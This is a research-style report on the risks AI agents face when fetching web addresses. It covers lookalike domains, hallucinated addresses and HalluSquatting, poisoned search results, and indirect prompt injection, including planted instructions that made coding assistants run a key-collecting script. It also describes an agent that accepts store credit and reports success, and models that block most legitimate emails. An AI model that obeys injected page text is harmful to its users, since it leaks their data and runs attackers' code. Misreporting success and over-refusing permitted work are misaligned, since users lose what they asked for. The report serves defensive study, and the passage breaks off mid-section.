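# Trust risks when AI agents fetch web addresses: domain identity, content integrity and fit with the task

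## What an agent trusts when it fetches a web page

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools, which are software that can search the web, run code, read files or send messages. A fetch tool requests a web address and passes the returned text to the model. Agents use it to look up documentation, compare prices, check the news or find the form a user needs, and often no person sees the pages it returns.

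Whenever an agent fetches a web page, it relies on three assumptions. The first, domain identity, is that the person or organisation that appears to control the domain really does. The second, content integrity, is that the returned page is the one other visitors get, with nothing hidden in it for the agent. The third, task fit, is that fetching the address and acting on the page's contents serve what the user asked for. These categories are only a way to organise the risks. No technical standard defines them, and a single attack can violate more than one of the assumptions.

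### The parts of a web address

Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026), in *ClaimMirage*, a study of how language models judge domain names, illustrate their cases with a fictional company called ExampleCorp, whose official domain is example.com. Suppose ExampleCorp publishes its refund rules at `https://help.example.com/refunds?lang=en#deadline`. (Internet standards set aside example.com and names ending in .test for illustrations like this one, so nobody can register them.)

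| Part | In the example | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Whoever writes the link, within what the server supports |
| Subdomain | `help` | Whoever holds the registrable domain |
| Registrable domain | `example.com` | Whoever registered it |
| Path | `/refunds` | Whoever runs the site |
| Parameters | `?lang=en` | Whoever writes the link |
| Fragment | `#deadline` | Whoever writes the link |

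Only the registrable domain ties the address to an owner. It consists of a public suffix, an ending under which unrelated parties may register names, plus the label to its left. The suffix can have more than one label. Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display*, advice from the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, gives bbc.co.uk as a registrable domain, because co.uk is the suffix. Software therefore needs a list of suffixes to find the registrable domain, since taking the last two labels every time would treat all companies under co.uk as a single owner.

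An attacker who owns a domain can choose the text in the rest of the address. Someone who registers exampel.test, with two letters swapped, can create the host name `example.com.refunds.exampel.test` and serve a page there under the path `/official/examplecorp`. The address begins with the real company's domain, but the domain that identifies the owner is at the end of the host name. An address may also include a user name before an @ sign. In `https://example.com@exampel.test`, the real domain is the user name, and the request goes to exampel.test.

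*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of disguised malicious addresses, builds its tests on this freedom. The tests keep a known malicious domain fixed and put the disguise in the subdomain, the path or the parameters. The same disguise fits any domain, so an attacker who loses one domain can reuse the wording on the next.

Even the registrable domain offers only partial protection against an attacker, who can't register example.com while ExampleCorp holds it but can register an unclaimed name that resembles it. The attacker can also put the word "official" in that name, but as Chiba and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean the company has confirmed it.

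### One fetch, step by step

Two working tools have public documentation detailed enough to follow a fetch from beginning to end: Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, for the company's Claude models, and Docker's *Fetch Tool*, for agents built with that company's software. With the refund page as the target, a fetch goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes a tool call containing the address. Anthropic's tool accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in earlier search results. It refuses ones the model has made up.
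2. The tool compares the host name with any list of permitted or forbidden domains that the operator has set. In Docker's case this is a comparison of strings, made before any network traffic.
3. The tool looks up help.example.com in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and gets back the numerical address of a server.
4. The tool opens an encrypted connection, and the server presents a certificate for the name.
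5. The tool sends its request, which includes the path and the parameters. Docker's tool can only send GET requests, the kind meant for reading.
6. The server returns a page or a redirect, which is a reply that sends the client on to another address. Docker's tool checks each new target against the operator's list. The check matters because, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, a link can start on a trusted domain and immediately lead somewhere else.
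7. The tool turns the page into plain text or Markdown, a simple text format, and cuts it off at a size limit. Anthropic's tool does not run the scripts that many sites use to build their pages, and it may return a stored copy in place of the current version.
8. The tool's output goes into the context, which is all the text the model has before it at that moment: instructions, conversation and tool results. The model then produces its next step, perhaps an answer, perhaps another tool call.

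The last step can lead back to the first. Links on a fetched page have appeared in the conversation, so under Anthropic's rule the agent may fetch them too. Whoever wrote the page can therefore propose which page the agent fetches next.

The model only requests the page and reads the result. Ordinary software handles everything in between and passes little of the information it gathers to the model. The result fields that Anthropic documents are the address, the content with its title, and the time of retrieval. They don't include the certificate or any redirects. To judge who is behind a page, a model therefore has to rely mostly on the address and the page's own text.

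### What a certificate establishes

The "s" in https means the connection is secured by TLS (Transport Layer Security), which encrypts traffic between a client and a server. Before sending anything private, the client checks a certificate that a certificate authority has issued for the domain name. A successful check establishes that outsiders on the network cannot read or alter the traffic and that the server holds the key that goes with that name. Chromium warns that over plain http, someone on the network may have changed the page on its way, in which case the domain no longer describes the true source.

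A "domain validated" certificate ties a cryptographic key to a domain. It carries no information about the site's reputation, its safety or the real-world identity of its operator. Aas (2015) explained this in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* while preparing to launch Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that planned to issue certificates of this kind. The person who registered exampel.test can get a valid certificate for it, whether or not they are honest.

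Aas argued that certificate authorities are badly placed to refuse certificates to malicious sites. They don't continuously monitor what a site publishes, pages change much faster than certificates do, and an attacker refused by one authority can go to another. As a concession to people uneasy with this position, Let's Encrypt checked Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing certificates, but it dropped the check in January 2019.

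Many people think https guarantees more than this. According to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, Google found in 2021 that only 11 percent of study participants correctly understood the browser's lock icon, and most phishing sites displayed it too. An agent makes the same mistake if it trusts a page because the address starts with https.

### One refund claim, three ways to go wrong

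Suppose a user asks an agent to find ExampleCorp's refund rules and file a claim for a broken kettle. The genuine page lists a 30-day refund period and links to a claim form on example.com. Any one of the three assumptions can fail here while the other two hold.

Only the domain is false in this example. The agent fetches a page from example-refunds.test, which a stranger has registered. The page is an exact copy of ExampleCorp's, every visitor gets the same text, and its link goes to the real claim form. The agent therefore reads the correct rules and files a valid claim. But the stranger can change the deadline or the link tomorrow, and an agent that has come to rely on the site would have no warning.

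An agent can fetch the right page from the right domain and still get false content. Suppose a user wants a refund for a kettle that broke three weeks ago, and the agent fetches the refund page from help.example.com, which belongs to ExampleCorp. An intruder has changed the server so that automated visitors get a version with a false 14-day deadline. The agent reports that the claim is too late, and the user drops it. An attacker doesn't have to break into the server to do this. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) lists compromised advertising networks, content delivery systems and text that users submit as other ways to get material onto a site one does not control.

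Task fit can fail without an attacker, because a company has interests of its own. Suppose a user asks an agent to get a refund from ExampleCorp. The domain and page are genuine, and every visitor sees the same content. Above the claim form, ExampleCorp offers immediate store credit, and the terms say plainly that accepting it waives the refund. The agent takes the credit and reports success, even though the user wanted money back.

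Evidence for one assumption is therefore poor evidence for the others. A list of approved domains would have stopped the agent at example-refunds.test but allowed it to continue in the other two cases. OpenAI likewise cautions that a page isn't trustworthy just because its address is safe to load. Comparing the content served to agents with the content served to browsers would have exposed the 14-day deadline. The store credit looks wrong only when compared with the user's original request.

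### What a person would have noticed

The web's defences assume that a person is reading the page. Chromium says the address in the browser's bar is often the only security information users see directly, and that the web's security model relies on them knowing that google.com has a legitimate organisation behind it and google-update.com does not. That is a lot to expect, given how few people understood the lock icon. Still, a customer on example-refunds.test might at least notice the address and question it, and a customer who wants money back would probably stop at the words "store credit".

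A person who visited the altered page, however, would see nothing odd, because the server would show them the unaltered version, and they would file the claim in time. A user who later opened the page to check the agent's answer would find a 30-day deadline and conclude that the agent had misread the page.

Conversion to text also removes many of the cues that readers use without thinking. On screen, a customer's comment appears at the bottom under a stranger's name, and an advertisement appears in a box. In plain text, both may follow the refund rules as ordinary paragraphs. Some of the text an agent receives never appeared on screen at all. Lan and colleagues study one example, the titles and descriptions stored in a page's metadata, which assistants read when they preview a link.

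In the sequence they trace, a user pastes a link, asks for a summary and gets a harmless one back. The user sees only the request and the summary, not the preview, its entry into the context, the change in the agent's behaviour or any outgoing request. Some assistants preview every link that comes up in conversation, so the user may not have asked for a fetch.

### Why page text can pass for an instruction

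The false page can carry instructions as well as a false fact. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read, to make the agent act for the attacker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. The applicant needs no access to the system, because the system reads the CV. On the refund page, the equivalent might be a customer comment telling any AI assistant to attach the user's order history to the claim and send a copy elsewhere.

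Security researchers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning one with legitimate powers that someone misleads into using them on their behalf. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare gave a compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write in its own system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler then used its own permission to overwrite the billing records, which the user had no right to change.

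Hardy traced the accident to a program that "serves two masters" and had no way to specify whose authority it was using when it opened a file. The remedy was to tie each permission to the specific thing it covers. The user would give the program the right to write to one particular file, and a file's name alone would not grant access.

An agent is in a worse position than the compiler. Like the compiler, it combines powers (its user's logged-in account, private files and internet connection) with requests from people who have none of them. But the compiler received the user's file name through a separate, known route, whereas an agent receives its instructions and the pages it reads as text in one context. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable", and doubts that anyone can fix the problem the way programmers fixed SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands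 into a database query. They passed the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs it as a command. A language model has no separate channel for such input, because it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the tokens so far.

Developers use software that wraps each piece of text in markers for its role (system instructions, user message, the model's own reasoning, tool output), and they train the model to treat tool output as information, not as orders. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model internally treats text according to these markers. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the model's internal activity which marker enclosed a passage. Because the passages were the same under every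 marker, the probe could learn only the marker's effect on that activity.

They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output. Across four models, the probe still assigned an average probability of 76 to 88 percent to the text being the user's, and at most 20 percent to it being tool output. The way the text sounded affected the result more than its label did. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

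*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes a more general argument with a theorem. Suppose trusted and untrusted text reach a model in a single stream, and the system decides what counts as a command from the text and the model's own computation alone. An attacker can then write text with whatever features that decision relies on, so any boundary learned this way can be forged. The theorem rules out a guarantee against forgery, but it doesn't establish how often a well-trained model is actually fooled. Labels can still help reduce how often that happens, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates them as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. To get a guarantee, the first paper proposes a trusted component outside the model that records where each piece of text came from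 and controls which actions go ahead.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data could still do damage even if instructions and data were perfectly separated, for instance by supplying a false value that the agent passes to its next tool. The 14-day deadline is data of this kind. It contains no instructions, and the agent is right to read it as information, but it still costs the user the refund.

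## Where the address comes from

An agent can get an address from four sources: the user, a search engine, a link on a page it has already fetched, or the model's memory. Knowing the source narrows down who could have chosen the destination, but does not establish who owns it.

| Origin | Who could have chosen the address | What the origin is evidence of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | The user, or whoever sent the user the link | The user wants this page | Whether the user mistyped it or copied a scammer's link |
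| Search result | Anyone who can get a page into the results | The page exists and matches the query | Who runs the site |
| Link on a fetched page | The page's author, or anyone who can post there | Someone wanted readers to go there | Who that was, and whether the target has changed hands |
| Model's memory | Nobody, though an attacker can predict the guess | The address resembles text in the training data | Whether it exists and who owns it |

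An address pasted by the user is good evidence of task fit because it shows which page the user wants. Often, though, users only name what they want, such as "ExampleCorp's refund rules", and the agent has to search for the address or recall it. Most of the failures that researchers have measured happen at that step.

The value of a link as evidence depends on who wrote it. ExampleCorp's link on help.example.com to the claim form on example.com is good evidence of the form's address, because the company knows its own domains. A link in a customer's comment on the same page could come from anybody. Links can also go out of date. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes the former domain of a JavaScript package that still gets 433 downloads a week. The registration had lapsed and the domain was for sale,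 yet GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, still referred to it in code. Anyone who bought the domain would receive the traffic from everything that still points there.

Attackers also write the linking pages. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, published in July 2025 by the internet security company Netcraft, describes a fake programming service for the Solana cryptocurrency network that sent payments to the attacker's wallet. The attacker promoted it through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories, using fake accounts with convincing histories. At least five people copied the code into their own public projects, some of which show signs of being built with AI coding tools. An agent that checked the address against several of the promotional pages would have found that they agreed, because one attacker created them all.

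### Addresses the model makes up

When a model writes an address from memory, it predicts likely text. Company addresses follow regular patterns, so a likely address is often a real one, especially if it appeared many times in the training data. If the real address wasn't in the training data, the model can still produce one that fits the pattern, such as examplecorp-refunds.test. Fetching an invented domain usually fails harmlessly because nobody has registered it, but it becomes dangerous if somebody does.

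Li and Gao measured how often models invent domains in code. They put about 105,000 programming questions to four models, requested the addresses that appeared in the answers, and checked with a registrar whether the unreachable domains were available. Between 1.67 and 3.35 percent of the domains were invented or expired, depending on the model. Asking for a package recommendation raised the rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, from 0.32 percent on the plain questions to 4.58 percent. All four models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

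Results were worse for login pages. Netcraft asked models of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands, using ordinary wording such as a request from someone who had lost a bookmark. The answers contained 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. A count of distinct domains doesn't show how often users would be sent to a wrong one, because a model may give the same correct domain hundreds of times and each wrong one only once. The count therefore doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that more than one user in three could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. Netcraft's more useful finding is that the models did worse on regional banks and credit unions than on global brands, which it attributes to these institutions appearing rarely in training data.

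The largest count comes from *Phantom Squatting* (June 2026) by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against this kind of attack. To draw out invented addresses, Unit 42 gave two small models 685,339 prompts about 913 brands. It collected 2.1 million distinct addresses, about 37 percent of which led nowhere. Of those, half were made-up paths on real domains and another 40 percent were made-up subdomains of real domains. An outsider can't register either kind. The remaining 10.8 percent, or roughly 87,600 addresses, used domains that nobody owned. Unit 42's headline figure of about 250,000 unregistered domains is hard to reconcile with this breakdown, since 87,600 addresses can't contain more than 87,600 domains.

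Unit 42 then watched for people registering the invented names. On March 8, 2026, its models produced 13 addresses at a domain resembling a national postal service's online marketplace. On March 31, someone registered that domain and put up a fake shop that collected payment details. In another case the gap was 51 days. Unit 42 presents these cases as attackers exploiting the models' inventions, but it doesn't show that any of the attackers got the name from a model. A fraudster would also think of a brand plus "login" or "business" unaided, and an attacker had registered one of the domains 11 months before Unit 42's models generated it. Either way, the agent arrives at the fraudster's site whenever the model generates a name the fraudster has chosen. Blocklists offer little help at first, since a new domain has no record of abuse.

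### HalluSquatting: registering the guess in advance

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberate version of the attack, which they call adversarial hallucination squatting, or HalluSquatting. The attacker asks models for something popular, registers the wrong names they give most often and waits for agents to use them.

Their first target was GitHub, a site where programmers publish projects in repositories. A repository's address consists of GitHub's domain, the owner's account name and the project's name. Users tend to remember only the project's name, so they ask an assistant to "clone" (download) it and leave the assistant to fill in the owner. Checking the registrable domain won't catch a wrong owner, because the domain is GitHub's either way. The publisher's identity is in the path, and anyone can open an account under an unused name.

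The researchers asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to clone each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. Ten of the repositories dated from 2025 and were trending on GitHub, and five dated from 2013 to 2018. The models gave the wrong owner 92.4 percent of the time for the recent repositories and 0.9 percent of the time for the older ones. In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent repository, the model never gave the right owner.

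The likely reason is that a model can't name an owner who wasn't in its training data, which stops at a cutoff date. Spira and colleagues report that each model was right only about repositories older than its cutoff. But the older repositories were also more popular. Each had over 180,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, while the most popular recent one had 51,000, so some of the gap may reflect how often the names appear online. Newer models' training data will include the projects of 2025, but those models will have the same difficulty with projects that start trending after their own cutoffs.

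When the models didn't know the owner, they often made the same guess, commonly that the owner had the same name as the project. For a project called DeepTutor, all six models produced `deeptutor/deeptutor`, 209 times in 600 attempts, although the real owner is an account called HKUDS. In 27 percent of the queries about recent repositories, the model named an owner that didn't exist and that anyone could have registered. The researchers collected 1,616 distinct owner-and-project names, and 18 of the registrable ones came from two or more models.

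When several models give the same wrong address, an attacker doesn't need to know which model a victim uses. One free account can catch requests from users of all of them, whereas different mistakes would each need a separate registration. The mistakes follow a regular enough pattern that an attacker could register an account named after every project that starts trending, without querying any model.

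Li and Gao seem to contradict this. They found that the domains their four models invented overlapped by only 0.70 percent, and suggested that inventions are specific to each model. But 18 out of 1,616 is also about one percent. Both figures count distinct names, most of which only one model produced, whereas an attacker cares how often each name comes up. For DeepTutor, one shared name made up about a third of all answers. The prompts also differed. Asking for a named project gives every model the same word to build its guess from, while an open programming question leaves more room for their answers to differ.

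To test the whole attack, Spira and colleagues registered the most common wrong name for librepods, a project that makes Apple's AirPods work with other devices. They kept the public copy harmless and added hostile instructions only on their own test machines. They ran 20 trials with each of six coding assistants, which fetched the false repository in 35 to 100 percent of trials. In 20 to 65 percent of trials, the assistant also carried out the planted instructions, which included running a script that collected access keys. GitHub told the researchers that it saw no security risk on its side because creating repositories under available names is expected behaviour.

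### How attackers get into search results

Search engines mostly return pages that exist, so their results rarely point to domains nobody owns. But anyone can publish a page, and some people do so to deceive. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) counted 439 malicious domains among the 125,555 that search engines returned, about one in 290. Different engines tended to return the same malicious domains for the same query, so a second engine is a weak check on the first.

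Inside Retail's *ChatGPT is reportedly sending shoppers to scam sites* gives the security company ESET's account of how attackers get scam sites into AI answers. They publish large numbers of AI-written pages full of likely search terms, and they plant links and false telephone numbers in forum posts and press releases, which AI tools then repeat as fact. The second method works because AI answers draw heavily on material that anyone can post. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites a measurement in which about 30 percent of the citations in answers to political questions led to user-written content.

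An attacker's page must appear in the search results, and the model must then choose it. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites a finding that AI search engines filter out older tricks for raising a page's ranking, but text aimed at the model that writes the answer still works.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how planted search results affect agents' recommendations. They replaced either the first or the first three real results with planted ones, then asked agents to recommend products and services in health, finance, law and consumer technology. Across 13 models, the rate at which the final answer recommended the attacker's choice ranged from 0.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

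Hidden instructions addressed to the agent succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time on average. The success rate was 37.2 percent when the attacker planted a fake authority, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both. Success rose with the number of distinct sources that agreed, but repeating one source made no difference. The vulnerable models apparently counted sources without checking whether they were independent. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already reached the top of the results, so their figures don't show how likely an agent is to encounter such an attack in ordinary use.

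Tests of real products give a better idea of those odds. For *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026), Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of some of the world's largest banks and retail brands. Of the 2,905 answers, 1.7 percent contained a malicious link. Only 0.28 percent of individual links were malicious, but answers contained about seven links each.

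Shopping questions produced higher rates. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test by the company Podqi covering about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15 percent of Perplexity's answers, 8 percent of ChatGPT's and 4 percent of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 percent recommended it and 9 percent warned against it. Podqi counts shops selling knock-offs as risky, so its rates aren't comparable with Netcraft's. Smaller brands did worse, as they did when models answered from memory.

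Some false sites pass for the official one. Chiba and colleagues cite research in which AI search accepted false claims to be official, and Landymore gives an example in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending "Products" That Are Just Scams*. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and no longer has its own website, so cloned shops had no genuine competitor in the results. ChatGPT sent people looking for the retailer's bags to these clones, including one with "official" in its domain name.

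Downloads carry the same risk. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI chatbots may be sending victims to malicious websites*, Microsoft saw AI tools recommend fake sites for well-known PC utilities. Downloads from those sites gave attackers remote access to the user's computer.

### Fetching only what search returned

One remedy is to forbid the agent from fetching any address that didn't come from a search. Spira and colleagues propose something close to this, a fetch tool that won't run until a search has taken place. Their data support the idea. When models in the coding assistant Cursor searched first, they found the right repository in 93.4 percent of runs, compared with 4 of 442 runs when they didn't search. The models chose whether to search, so this isn't a randomised comparison, but it is hard to see what else could produce so large a gap.

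Those decisions were erratic, which is a reason to put the rule in software. When the user typed "clone librepods", Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched and Gemini 3 Flash searched in 95 percent of runs. When the user asked the assistant to print the clone command instead, Sonnet searched in 80 percent of runs and Gemini in 10 percent.

A search doesn't always turn up the right address. When asked to "clone" a project called antigravity-manager, Gemini 3 Flash searched every time but still chose the wrong repository in 55 percent of runs, because of a clash of names. Spira and colleagues found a harder case on ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons to AI assistants. Three add-ons with Chinese documentation didn't appear in the top ten results for an English request, and in all 30 trials the assistant chose a name that nobody had registered. A strict rule allowing only names returned by a search would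 have blocked those names, but it would have left only wrong add-ons to choose from. It would also stop working once an attacker registered one of the names with an English description, because the search could then return it.

*Scam2Prompt* (2025) tested search as a way to check addresses. The models had to search for evidence about any address they meant to put in their code, and refuse to write the code if the address looked unsafe. The share of outputs containing a malicious address fell from 50.04 to 29.41 percent. The test was built to expose scam addresses, so neither figure is a rate for everyday programming. In many of the remaining failures, the search found nothing and the model went ahead anyway, or the results didn't clearly identify the scam. In others, the results contained evidence of the scam but the model didn't act on it.

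The rule is worth having for new projects, where a model's memory of the address is nearly always wrong. The case is weaker for a large bank's login page, because a model may well remember that address correctly and search occasionally returns a malicious link. An agent could compare the remembered address with the search result and treat a mismatch as a warning. A match would be less informative, since attackers can register the names that models tend to guess and then get them into search results.

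Search is also a poor way to find out who owns a domain. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026) found that web search was unreliable and sometimes made the models' judgments worse, while giving them the domain's registration record helped a great deal.

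## Who controls a domain, and whether a model can tell

Once an agent has an address, it has to decide whether the domain belongs to the organisation the user has in mind, often with little evidence besides the domain name.

### How a name misleads

A lookalike domain may rely on a misspelling. For example, exampel.test swaps two letters of example.com, exmple.test drops one, examp1e.test replaces the l with a digit, and exarnple.test replaces the m with an r and an n, which together look like an m. *Training Large Language Models for Advanced Typosquatting Detection* (Welch, 2025) lists these tricks, along with changing the ending, as in example.test, and using a letter from another alphabet, such as the Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a". Some of these tricks depend mainly on how the address looks. A model that reads the address as text is less likely to mistake rn for m, but it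 still has to know the right spelling and compare the address with it.

An attacker can also add a word to a correctly spelled brand name, as in example-refunds.test. Spelling alone can't distinguish such a name from a legitimate one, because companies register names like this too. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* gives google-web.com as a domain that Google owns, and notes that brands often register likely lookalikes to keep them from attackers. Welch trained a small model that recognised lookalikes with 98 percent accuracy, but it flagged duke-energy.com, the genuine site of the American utility Duke Energy.

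The attacker may instead put the known name in the subdomain, path or parameters of a URL on an unrelated domain, as in `claims-desk.test/?site=example.com`. Software can defeat this trick by extracting the registrable domain, `claims-desk.test`, but that doesn't show who owns it, and the name doesn't resemble any particular known name.

Most malicious domains have nondescript names. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.52 million domains that at least five security scanners had flagged between January and May 2026. Of those that attackers appeared to have registered themselves, 8.4 percent contained a well-known brand name. This figure is rough because the count misses many misspellings and includes 5,900 matches for "logi", which the researchers assign to Logitech but which also occurs in every name containing "login". Even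 so, an agent that only checked for resemblance to a famous brand would probably not flag most of these domains.

### Genuine names that no longer deserve trust

An organisation can lose control of its site without losing its domain. When an attacker breaks into a site and adds pages, the name, the registration record and the certificate all remain genuine. TechRadar describes an active law firm's website where somebody had hidden pages recommending British casinos, as part of an effort to get ChatGPT to recommend gambling sites.

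Mashood and Nabeel estimate that 10.7 percent of malicious domains are hacked ones, while *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025), which covers only phishing, puts the share at about a third. Neither figure can be exact, because outsiders have to infer whether a domain was hacked. Mashood and Nabeel count a domain as hacked if it ranked among the 500,000 most popular or was at least three years old when a scanner first flagged it. By that rule, an old domain that an attacker had bought would also count as hacked.

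Buyers often take over domains after their registration lapses. According to ITPro's *Expired domains are a goldmine for hackers*, the security company Infoblox counted about 65,000 expired domains changing hands every day in the first half of 2026, nearly one in five of all newly observed domains. Some buyers are honest, but others want the links and good reputation that the previous owner built up. According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, Infoblox estimates by extrapolation that one group spent over $7 million on more than 10,000 names.

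An agent can reach such a domain through reputable sources. TechRadar's account of the casino scheme includes an arts charity's former domain, which now promotes gambling. The BBC, CNN and Bloomberg had all linked to the domain, and their links were correct at the time. A model that learned from their articles may still associate the domain with the charity.

On a large platform, the domain's owner and the page's author are different people. Anyone can publish a document on Google Docs or a site on GitHub Pages. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) chose phishing pages on such platforms to test email agents, because models associate those domains with legitimacy. Some platforms give each user a separate host name and have put their domain on the Public Suffix List, so that software treats each user as a separate owner. That doesn't work where all users share one host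 name, as on Google Docs or in the HalluSquatting experiments on GitHub. An operator who approves google.com for fetching also approves every document that strangers share there.

### Disguised addresses: MalURLBench

*MalURLBench*, published in January 2026, tests whether models accept a malicious domain when the rest of the address is reassuring. It contains 61,845 disguised addresses in ten scenarios, such as tracking a parcel or checking the weather. Kong and colleagues took the domains from public lists of phishing, malware, fraud and hacked sites. They wrote three disguises for each scenario, had OpenAI's GPT-4o produce variations, and kept 15 per scenario. Each model received a short message recommending one of these addresses and had to rate the risk. An attack counted as successful if the model's written answer accepted the address.

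Across 12 models, the attack's overall success rate ranged from 32.9 percent against GPT-3.5 Turbo to 99.9 percent against Mixtral 8x7B. When the disguises did badly against a model, an automated process rewrote them, using records of why they had failed, until they did better. The 32.9 percent figure includes the effect of this rewriting. Before it, the success rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged about 14 percent across the ten scenarios.

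The wording of the test biased the results in both directions. In seven of the ten scenarios, the message around the link described it as "official" or "trusted", so the models weren't judging the address alone. But they were also instructed to act as security assessors, which should have made them more suspicious than an agent doing an ordinary task. A small side test suggests that the disguise itself had an effect. Llama 3 8B accepted two addresses with a manipulated structure in 60 and 75 percent of 20 attempts each, compared with 15 and 20 percent for two attacks that left the structure unchanged.

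Some of the disguises included a known site's domain, and others contained an inviting phrase, as in `claims-desk.test/?this-is-a-popular-refund-service`. The inviting phrases succeeded 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.9 percent for the borrowed domains. Kong and colleagues suggest that models have seen famous domains often enough to detect one in an odd place, whereas an inviting phrase has no correct form to compare it with. If so, a filter that checks only for borrowed brand names will miss the more effective disguise.

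The models were also least careful where the stakes seemed low. Weather links succeeded 82.9 percent of the time, more often than links for food orders and parcels, which involve payments and home addresses. Being less careful with weather links leaves an agent exposed, since a page reached through a weather query can carry hidden instructions as easily as any other.

As a defence, Kong and colleagues built URLGuard, a separate small model that checks an address before the agent can use it. They started from Llama 2 7B, which had accepted nearly everything, and trained it on 140 disguised and 140 normal addresses. The disguised addresses all came from the shopping scenario, and they tested the filter on the other nine scenarios. Attack success fell by an average of 81 percentage points, to zero or nearly zero in several scenarios, but was still 61 percent for music and 70 percent for weather.

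Such a large improvement from 280 examples suggests that the disguises have a recognisable style. GPT-4o helped produce nearly all of them, so an attacker who wrote differently might get past the filter. The published results also cover only malicious addresses, so they don't measure how many legitimate ones URLGuard would reject, and a filter that rejected every address would have scored even better.

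### What newer models do

*MalURLBench* tested 12 models dating from 2023 to 2025, and it recorded their written verdicts on URLs, not whether they would visit them. In tests from later in 2026, models were more suspicious, sometimes far too suspicious.

Litvak had 11 models decide whether to follow the links in 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing. On average across six general-purpose sets of instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 blocked 94.7 percent of the phishing emails but also 51.7 percent of the legitimate ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 blocked 96.9 percent of the phishing emails and 70.2 percent of the legitimate ones, while the older GPT-4o-mini blocked 32.8 and 15.1 percent. In a trial during development, a model shown only the addresses, without the emails, rejected a third of the legitimate ones, citing signs of phishing that weren't there.

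Litvak gave the models a more specific instruction, to check whether the link's domain matched the sender's, and GPT-4o-mini's detection rate rose to 93.7 percent with 3.8 percent false alarms. But nearly all the honest emails in the test had matching domains. When Litvak tried 100 honest emails that linked elsewhere, for instance to a shared document, the model blocked 72. Attackers can also easily pass the check by registering one domain and using it for both the sender and the link. On the 73 phishing emails that did this, detection fell to 30.1 percent.

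*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models as agents on local copies of 363 reported scam websites, giving them ordinary tasks such as booking a rental. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step, for example by paying or entering a password. GPT-5.6 Luna was deceived on 11 percent of the sites and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 35 percent, with the other four models in between.

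The agents judged the sites mainly by their contents rather than their addresses. Hiding the address from three of the models raised the deception rate by only two percentage points, a difference too small to be conclusive. When agents detected a scam, only 3.2 percent of their responses cited the address alone. Relying on the contents was reasonable in this test because the researchers had made sure that every scam site displayed a warning sign, such as a fee for withdrawing a prize, before the final step. On an exact copy of a genuine page, like the one at example-refunds.test, the address would have been the only clue.

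### Claims of safety inside the name: ClaimMirage

In *ClaimMirage* (September 2026), Chiba and colleagues studied one influence on such judgments in isolation: words in a domain name that deny it is harmful, such as "not-phishing", or claim approval, such as "official". They tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Llama 3.3 70B, three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each request contained one domain name, and the model had to decide whether to raise a security alert.

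All the test names imitated one of 64 brands. An equivalent name for ExampleCorp would be exampel-developer-test.test, and adding the claim "not-phishing" would make it exampel-developer-test-not-phishing.test. Any extra text might change the verdict, so the researchers compared each claim with a matched control, a harmless term with the same number of letters and hyphens. The control for "not-phishing" was "not-archived", and the control for "official" was "optional".

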